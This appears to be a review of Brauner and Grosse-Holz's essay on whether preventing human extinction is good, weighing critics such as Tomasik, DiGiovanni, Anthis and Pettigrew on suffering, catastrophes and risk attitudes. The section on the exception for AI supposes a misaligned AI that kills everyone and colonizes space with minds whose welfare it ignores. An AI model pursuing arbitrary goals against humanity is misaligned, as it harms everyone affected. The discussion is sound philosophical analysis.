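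Some of the essay's examples are strange. We might come to believe that fundamental physics involves some kind of experience. We might be living in a simulation and able to influence what lies outside it. Or we might find a way to cooperate with distant agents we can never contact, by reasoning about what they would do. The authors admit that these ideas look weird, and they rely mostly on the possibility of discoveries nobody has thought of yet. Their evidence is that people have repeatedly discovered new things to care about. Concern for wild animals' suffering, for instance, is fairly recent.

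Another footnote estimates how much this could matter to a person who gives no weight to creating new value. The authors call the inputs wild guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about.
- If it does, altruistic agents spend 25% of their resources on reducing the disvalue they find.
- Future agents spend 40 times as much on aims parallel to our reflected preferences as on aims anti-parallel to them.
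- A unit of resources relieves as much disvalue as it could create.

Of all the resources that agents spend on either of these two kinds of aim, about one fortieth, or 2.5%, creates new disvalue, and about 5% (0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40)) relieves existing disvalue. Survival then relieves about twice as much disvalue as it creates, so even a strict pessimist should welcome it. The authors treat this result as an upper bound because altruists might run out of disvalue to relieve.

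The result is sensitive to the first guess. If the chance is about 10% instead of 20%, the amounts of suffering relieved and created are equal. Tomasik puts the chance that he would, on reflection, find suffering throughout much of physics at perhaps 10%. The essay's 20% is broader because it covers every kind of discovery, but his estimate suggests that a well-informed pessimist could easily choose a figure near the break-even point.

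A bigger problem is that the estimate leaves out agents with orthogonal preferences. The authors assume that spending by self-interested agents has no effect, on average, on the beings already out there. They don't count the harm that such agents might do to new beings, including the sentient tools that the first part of the essay treats as a major danger. Suppose that indifferent agents spend ten times as many resources as the altruists and anti-altruists combined. The estimated surplus of relief over harm is only about 2.4% of the altruists' and anti-altruists' combined resources. Indifferent spending would erase that surplus if each unit caused even 1/400 as much disvalue as a unit spent deliberately causing it.

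Brauner and Grosse-Holz could appeal again to the efficiency of purpose-made minds and to owners' concern for their tools. Both replies may be right, but a factor of 400 is a lot for them to account for, and people who put suffering first, whom this argument is meant to persuade, are the least likely to assume that they do.

Tomasik also has a physical reason for doubt. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, while a civilization in space could use far more of it to run minds. He expects that even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and our descendants were committed to helping them, colonization would still increase total suffering. He also doubts that they would be so committed, because environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone and others wouldn't want to pay. He is somewhat more hopeful about physics. If people could re-engineer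 physical processes to contain less suffering without giving up much else they value, he thinks most would agree to it. But elsewhere the essay cites his worry that people who came to care about sentience in physics would more likely make it livelier than quieter.

### Catastrophes short of extinction

Efforts to prevent extinction also have side effects, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the most important factor for the most sceptical readers. For example, a programme that makes nuclear war less likely mostly prevents wars that some people would survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree with a view that GiveWell (2015) associated with some people interested in the very long-term future, that such wars hardly matter in the long run because humanity would eventually recover with much the same prospects.

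They define a global catastrophe as one that kills hundreds of millions of people and makes society collapse. The survivors might then develop dangerous technology in an arms race, with less caution than we would show, and their values might be worse than ours. Social progress today looks unusually good compared with most of history, and since nobody really understands what drives it, we can't be confident that it would start again. Paul Christiano is less worried. He expects continued moral reflection to lead to good values, so he thinks a rebuilt civilization would recover most of Earth's potential for altruism.

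According to a rough estimate in the essay, averting catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of averting extinction. The share can be this large because catastrophes are much more likely than extinction. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik reproduces, the median respondent gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing more than a billion people and a 1% chance of causing extinction. If catastrophes are ten times as likely, each would need to do only a twentieth of the long-term damage of extinction for averting them to have half the impact.

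Work to prevent extinction can also make the world more cooperative. Broad work on peace and coordination does this directly. Narrower projects such as disease surveillance may do it by reducing fear of attack, but the authors consider the effect of these projects on stability smaller and less certain. They see a trade-off, because the narrower projects also tend to be more neglected and so more promising for reducing extinction risk.

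A pessimist can't simply add the essay's 50% to the total, because it is a fraction of something he may consider bad. He has to compare the harm from a worse civilization after a catastrophe with the harm from making colonization more likely by preventing one. Gloor guesses that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would be 80% to 93% likely to delay colonization without preventing it, so removing those risks would make colonization perhaps 10% to 20% more likely. Gloor tentatively concludes that the gains in stability and better values don't outweigh this, though he says new insights might change his mind.

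In 2013 Tomasik argued that even a negative utilitarian might want to prevent catastrophes, because they could lead to war, then to a reckless race for advanced AI, and so to more suffering. In a note added in July 2015, he withdrew his support for work on extinction risks other than AI. Some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, now seemed to him fairly likely to kill everyone relative to their chance of only causing chaos, so preventing them would do more to keep space colonization possible than he had thought.

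The kind of work also matters. Tomasik's argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay never applied to disaster shelters, which help people survive a catastrophe but don't prevent it. For someone with his values, a shelter is worse because it makes colonization more likely, and it doesn't offer the benefit of a calmer world. The essay's case for side benefits is similarly much stronger for preventing a war than for helping humanity rebuild after one.

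### The verdict, and the exception for AI

To test the conclusion, Brauner and Grosse-Holz construct the moral view they expect to conflict with it most. Someone with this view is strongly disvalue-focused. She is also so sure of her values that future reflection could hardly change them, so wiser descendants could help her only by learning new facts. Her values are so unusual that even altruistic descendants would sometimes do the opposite of what she wants.

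Even she has some reasons to support preventing extinction. In rough order of importance, they are its side benefits, the chance of relieving existing disvalue, the chance that a replacement would be worse, and a small amount of option value. The authors conclude, with high uncertainty, that targeted work to prevent extinction would probably look "somewhat unexciting or neutral" to her. They also suggest that people with very disvalue-focused views would probably do better to improve the future in other ways.

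This concedes a great deal, but perhaps not enough. According to the abstract, the value of reducing extinction risk ranges from neutral on some views to extremely positive on others. But a footnote quoting Gloor, Pearce and Tomasik reports that all three seem to find the sign unclear from a purely suffering-focused perspective. Pearce says that the answer is "far from obvious", though he stresses that only humans or their successors could end the cruelty of nature. Gloor calls most of this work "unpromising" for views like his and says that some of it may even be negative. If the value could be either positive or negative on such views, zero may be a fair midpoint for the estimate, but the range should extend below zero.

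The heading of the essay's conclusion limits the "robustly positive" verdict to preventing extinction from causes other than AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make this exception because two of their arguments work differently for AI, not because they think AI matters less. First, a misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors who rebuild, so work against it brings little of the benefit that comes from averting smaller catastrophes. Second, human extinction would not leave space empty, because the AI would probably colonize it and might create many digital minds whose welfare it didn't care about. The comparison is then between colonization guided by human values and colonization by a machine with arbitrary values.

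For a pessimist, this second difference matters far more than the first. In the invented example, a replacement would be almost certain, so *p* would be close to 1. If the AI were otherwise like the replacement in that example, preventing extinction would be worth −20 + 25 = +5 instead of −7.5. The authors therefore think preventing extinction by AI is probably positive even on the most sceptical view.

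Tomasik agrees that AI is different. In the 2015 note where he gave up on reducing other extinction risks, he calls AI "a very different matter", since most AIs would spread suffering into the galaxy just as most human civilizations would. The essay quotes the note but omits this remark. Gloor also thinks work on AI alignment is probably positive, but that its results could vary widely. A nearly aligned AI might create many minds because its makers wanted happy ones, but be wrong about what makes a mind happy.

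## What have critics said, and how well does the essay stand up?

The essay was well received on the Effective Altruism Forum, though readers began to dispute it in the comments. A later reviewer there called it one of the best public analyses of an important question. The praise is sincere but not independent, because the reviewer had helped to fund the work and had given feedback on it. The reviewer also wrote without rereading the essay.

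The Foresight biography's claim that Grosse-Holz's joint work informed the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda is harder to confirm. The *GPI Research Agenda* (2017), published a year before the essay, already pointed out that prioritizing extinction risk presupposes a good future, so the essay did not introduce the question there. Two months after the essay, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, gave a numbered section to the "sign of the value of the continued existence of humanity". They thank three people by name, none of whom wrote the essay, along with "numerous colleagues" elsewhere. Some influence is plausible, but the only evidence for it in the agenda is the timing.

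### What Brauner said in the comments

One reader disputed the assumption that the sentient tools of indifferent agents would, on average, have neutral lives. The reader pointed out that breeding chickens for productivity gave them chronic pain, even though few people set out to hurt them, and that their wild relatives plausibly live better. Digital minds could suffer in a similar way if their makers designed them for one set of conditions and then used them in harsher ones.

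Brauner replied that we know too little about future tools to say, and agreed that the reader "could easily come to a different conclusion". He added that he had never given the argument about future agents' preferences "that much weight anyway" and found the later parts of the essay more robust. The reply is identifiable as Brauner's because it refers to his exchange with another commenter, Jacy Reese Anthis, who addresses him there as Jan.

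In that exchange Brauner listed the arguments he considered strong, in descending order: our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists, catastrophes short of extinction might do lasting harm, and other civilizations might be worse than ours. Surprisingly, the list omits the argument about preferences, which is the essay's main support for optimism about space. The first argument on the list rests on numbers that the essay calls wild guesses, and if one of them is halved, the argument only breaks even. It may matter more than the argument about preferences, but it is hard to see why it is more robust.

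Brauner also told Anthis he was more confident that preventing extinction is good than that it is the best thing to work on. Much of the later debate is about the second claim. Two years after publication, he wrote that he had not worked on the topic since, so the best replies to later critics have to come from the essay itself.

### DiGiovanni's critique

Anthony DiGiovanni published the most detailed response in 2021, also on the forum. He argues that the value of preventing extinction is not "robustly" positive, and that people who care about the long term have better options than working to prevent it. But he opposes making extinction more likely, because that would be uncooperative, might cause other catastrophes, and would discredit efforts to reduce suffering.

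DiGiovanni begins with the total welfarist view, on which enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that this view leads to what he called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one world holds a billion people with wonderful lives worth +100 each. Another holds ten billion people in agony, at −100 each, and a huge crowd whose lives are barely worth living, at +0.1 each. Once the crowd passes 11 trillion, the second world has the higher total and so counts as better. Counting suffering twenty times as heavily only raises the required crowd to about 201 trillion. DiGiovanni therefore favours views on which no amount of happiness can compensate for sufficiently intense suffering.

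Those views also have ugly implications. They can rank a mediocre world above a near-utopia that carries a tiny risk of a single moment of such suffering. DiGiovanni admits this, but replies that ordinary expected value reasoning also lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes outweigh everything else. He concludes only that we should be very unsure which view is right. Most of this is compatible with the essay, in which the verdict depends above all on how much one's moral view focuses on disvalue. The objection doesn't affect someone who is confident in a balanced view, but someone who only leans towards one should become less keen on preventing extinction after taking the alternative seriously, whereas the essay tends to treat moral uncertainty as a point in its favour.

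He also questions the hope that our descendants will be compassionate. The result might still not be good overall, even though they may well know more about ethics than we do and make better choices than we would. Any civilization that survives and spreads will probably be biased towards thinking existence worthwhile, so even its considered values might tolerate a great deal of suffering. This mainly worries people who already think suffering is given too little weight.

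He also raises a serious objection to the essay's use of Paul Christiano's argument that natural selection would favour patience more than selfishness. An AI that wants paper clips can be just as patient as an altruist, and so can a dictator who expects to live for ever. A defender of the essay could correctly reply that Christiano only had to show that altruists can survive the competition, but that gives no reason to expect them to win it.

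The most damaging objection for an optimist is also independent of any special concern for suffering. Many people who care about the long term think that value is complex: a really good future needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and much else, all together. Disvalue seems simpler, since intense pain is terrible without anything added to it. Suppose that a future needs five ingredients to be excellent and has an independent 50% chance of getting each. Only 1 future in 32 is then excellent. If an excellent future is worth 100 and every other future is worth −2 because of the pain in it, the expected value is about +1.2. With seven ingredients, 1 future in 128 is excellent and the expected value is about −1.2. (The numbers are again invented.)

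Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a partial answer in their claim that good futures will be further above zero than bad ones are below it. In the example, this means raising the 100 or moving the −2 closer to zero. Someone who thinks only happiness matters can also reject the premise, because happiness may be as simple as pain. For everyone else the objection stands, and the essay doesn't really address it. A reader had raised a related worry in 2018. If a third of humanity cared most about liberty, a third about earned reward and a third about bliss, then filling the universe with any one of these might horrify the other two groups. Brauner answered that such groups would gain a lot from compromise. The reader agreed, but doubted that any stable mechanism would bring one about.

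### The replacement and relief arguments again

DiGiovanni then takes the point of view of a pessimist about space and asks whether the essay's other arguments work. If colonization by someone else would be *x* times as bad as colonization by us, and has a probability *p* of happening after our extinction, then our survival is the lesser evil only if

*x* > 1 ÷ *p*

The essay's guess for *p* is 30%, so a replacement would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as we would be. He sees no good evidence for such a large gap. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and, in part, to animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and we have no other space-faring species for comparison. A species that had to evolve first would also start millions of years later and reach less of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim only that pessimists should move towards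 preventing extinction, which is compatible with DiGiovanni's formula. They do not claim that the condition holds.

DiGiovanni's objection is stronger against the essay's exception for AI, where *p* is close to 1 and the replacement need only be slightly worse than we are for the argument to work. He thinks it plausible, "though very tentatively so", that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If so, even the essay's best argument for a pessimist fails. Nobody has good evidence either way, which is a reason to be less confident in the essay's claim that preventing extinction by AI is positive on the most sceptical view.

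He accepts all of the essay's guesses about relieving existing suffering except the 40 to 1 ratio of spending on parallel to anti-parallel aims. He thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume, because people may try to help by spreading life, and suffering along with it. With the other guesses unchanged, the break-even ratio is 20 to 1. At 10 to 1, survival creates roughly twice as much disvalue as it relieves. Under the essay's definition, well-meaning people who spread suffering by mistake arguably don't have anti-parallel preferences, but the estimate still has to include the harm they cause.

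Wild animals are a particularly hard case. Suppose our descendants ended all wild-animal suffering on Earth but had a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wildlife to a million similar planets. The expected amount of suffering wildlife would be one Earth's worth, the same as if humans had gone extinct. DiGiovanni considers these figures conservative, and he doubts that people would agree to intervene in nature on Earth at all.

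These three objections matter mostly to pessimists, since the essay addressed its arguments to them. His reply on side benefits applies more widely. He grants that work to prevent extinction often makes the world more cooperative and prevents lesser disasters, and that this supports the essay's thesis. But someone who mainly wants those benefits should probably pursue them directly, since it would be a coincidence if trying to prevent extinction were also the best way to get them. This is a reason to doubt that the work should be a priority, even if its overall effect is good.

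### Critics who were less sure, and one who counted differently

In 2022 Pilz, Bergman and three colleagues responded to the essay in *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, written for a competition in which teams criticized influential ideas. They had committed to the critical side before doing most of their research, and most of them were new to the subject. They argue that some suffering may be too bad for any happiness to outweigh, and they list ways the future could go wrong, from permanent authoritarian rule to simulations full of suffering minds. They also cite an estimate that the average person's effect on the environment prevents about 14 million insect-years of life every year, which is a reason to keep humans around if insects' lives are bad.

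At the end, each member stated a probability that preventing extinction has positive expected value:

| Member | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| "ES" | 85% |
| Aaron Bergman | 30% for a button that only lowers the risk; 75% for actual work to lower it |
| Jac Liew | 55%, assuming classical utilitarianism |
| Hasan Asim | 50% |
| A member whose name is withheld | 95% for AI; 75% for other causes |

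After a month of looking for reasons against the essay's thesis, nobody on the team thought real efforts to prevent extinction were more likely to be bad than good. These are five people's opinions, not evidence about the future, but Bergman's two numbers are instructive. He doubts that survival is good in itself, and supports the work mainly because AI alignment would also make vast suffering less likely. He therefore thinks preventing supervolcano eruptions may be a poor use of resources or even harmful. His view is close to what the essay says to its most sceptical reader.

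Anthis (2022) is harder to reconcile with the essay because he doesn't give suffering extra weight. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, he lists the arguments on both sides, scores each for how strongly it suggests a good or bad future, and combines the scores by several methods. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the result varies with the method, so they are not probabilities that the future will be good or bad. The scores are subjective, many of the arguments overlap, and Anthis advises taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt".

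Anthis complains that Brauner and Grosse-Holz left out many of the arguments. He describes their essay and similar writings as concerned mainly with human intentions, the persistence of animal suffering and the ethics of creating happy beings. This is not quite fair, since the essay's second and third parts cover other civilizations, existing suffering and catastrophes short of extinction, and his own list includes versions of the first two. He is right that the essay neglects the simplicity of disvalue. He also calls appeals to option value circular because they assume that humanity will use its options well, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already discounted option value on much the same grounds. Brauner gave feedback on Anthis's piece.

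Anthis also thinks the future's expected value must be highly positive, not just above zero, before preventing extinction deserves priority, because we could work on improving the quality of the future instead. The essay does not try to show that the expected value is that high.

### Should expected value decide?

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew grants that the future has a large positive expected value but questions whether that settles what to do. His argument bears directly on Brauner and Grosse-Holz's, though he does not cite them.

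He starts with a birdwatcher who can be certain of seeing 49 new species at one reserve, or take a 50% chance of seeing 100 at another. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems perfectly rational to prefer the safe trip. To allow for this, Pettigrew uses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It replaces each outcome's probability with a weight:

weight = *R*(chance of doing at least this well) − *R*(chance of doing better)

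If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If *R*(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵, bad outcomes count for more and good ones for less. A birdwatcher with this attitude would accept a guaranteed 35 or so species in place of the gamble.

Pettigrew then imagines four futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of happiness. The last column follows from his numbers and Buchak's rule.

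| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for the cautious chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

In Pettigrew's example, a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, but a cautious chooser gives the miserable one almost five times as much weight as the happy one. A donation that makes extinction slightly less likely raises the chances of both futures. It is worth about a billion happy years of life by ordinary expected value, but it does harm by the cautious rule, under which a donation that hastens a painless extinction does good.

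Pettigrew extends this to people who aren't cautious themselves. A mountain guide roped to seven climbers should turn back if some of them would refuse a dangerous stretch, even if most would go on. He suggests that a choice that could harm future people should likewise give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply to an argument of this form and dispute that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk. If they are right, Pettigrew's argument fails for people who aren't cautious themselves, though it may still hold for those who are.

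The reversal also depends on both long futures being so improbable. If the happy one is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but their probabilities are 10% and 0.1%, the cautious chooser weights them at about 3.2% and 0.15%, and preventing extinction is good again. Reversing the ranking would then take an exponent of about 3 instead of 1.5. Pettigrew shows that his result survives large changes in the probability of extinction, but he doesn't test this kind of change. He does find that the result becomes fragile if the same money also makes good futures more likely relative to bad ones.

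Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermists' theory of value or with their consequentialism, but says of the right conclusion, "I confess, I don't know." Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimism relies on the very best futures, which a cautious rule gives less weight, so a reasonable person could decline to act on their title's claim even if it is true.

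### From survival to better futures

By 2025, forum users were debating a different question. During a week devoted to "existential choices", they discussed whether the next person or donation should go towards preventing extinction or towards improving the futures in which we survive. The *Discussion Thread* defines "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, since digital minds might hold most of the future's value, and counts only improvements made by means other than preventing extinction. One commenter objected that the two kinds of work are not easy to separate, as the essay's third part also suggests.

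Like the essay's critics, some participants disputed whether preventing extinction has positive value. One thought the future looked negative on our current trajectory, so preventing extinction would just multiply the harm. Another saw little value in creating future beings for their own sake. On that view, extinction would harm billions of people, but a bad future could harm astronomically more. A third leaned towards improving the future in principle but voted mildly for survival because they doubted that anyone knows how to improve the future.

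William MacAskill, who commented on the essay before publication, makes the opposing case in his work on better futures. He argues that a future can be worth having and still fall far short of what it could have been. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that survival would bring a future worth 25% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 25, or 5 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 75, or 60 points. These invented figures show only how much there is to gain, not how much a given effort would achieve, but they illustrate how the essay's thesis could be true even if preventing extinction isn't the top priority. Mogensen similarly argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone confident that survival is good needs to know how good it is before deciding how much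 weight to give it.

More radical critics doubt that we can even know whether preventing human extinction would do more good than harm. Kruus, for example, argues that moral progress cannot be extrapolated over millions of years. A forum commenter goes further and sees no good reason to think that enabling our descendants to exist is better for everyone affected than preventing them from existing, since either position rests on arbitrary judgement calls. The commenter would rather reduce the suffering of animals alive now.

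The essay is vulnerable to this criticism because many of its inputs are, as its authors say, guesses, and changing one can reverse a result. They could answer that a rough guess is better than none when a decision has to be made, but that works only if the guesses carry some information, which these critics deny. However, this doubt does not favour the essay's other opponents, because Anthis's scores and DiGiovanni's 10 to 1 are also judgement calls, as is any forecast that an effort to improve the far future will succeed.
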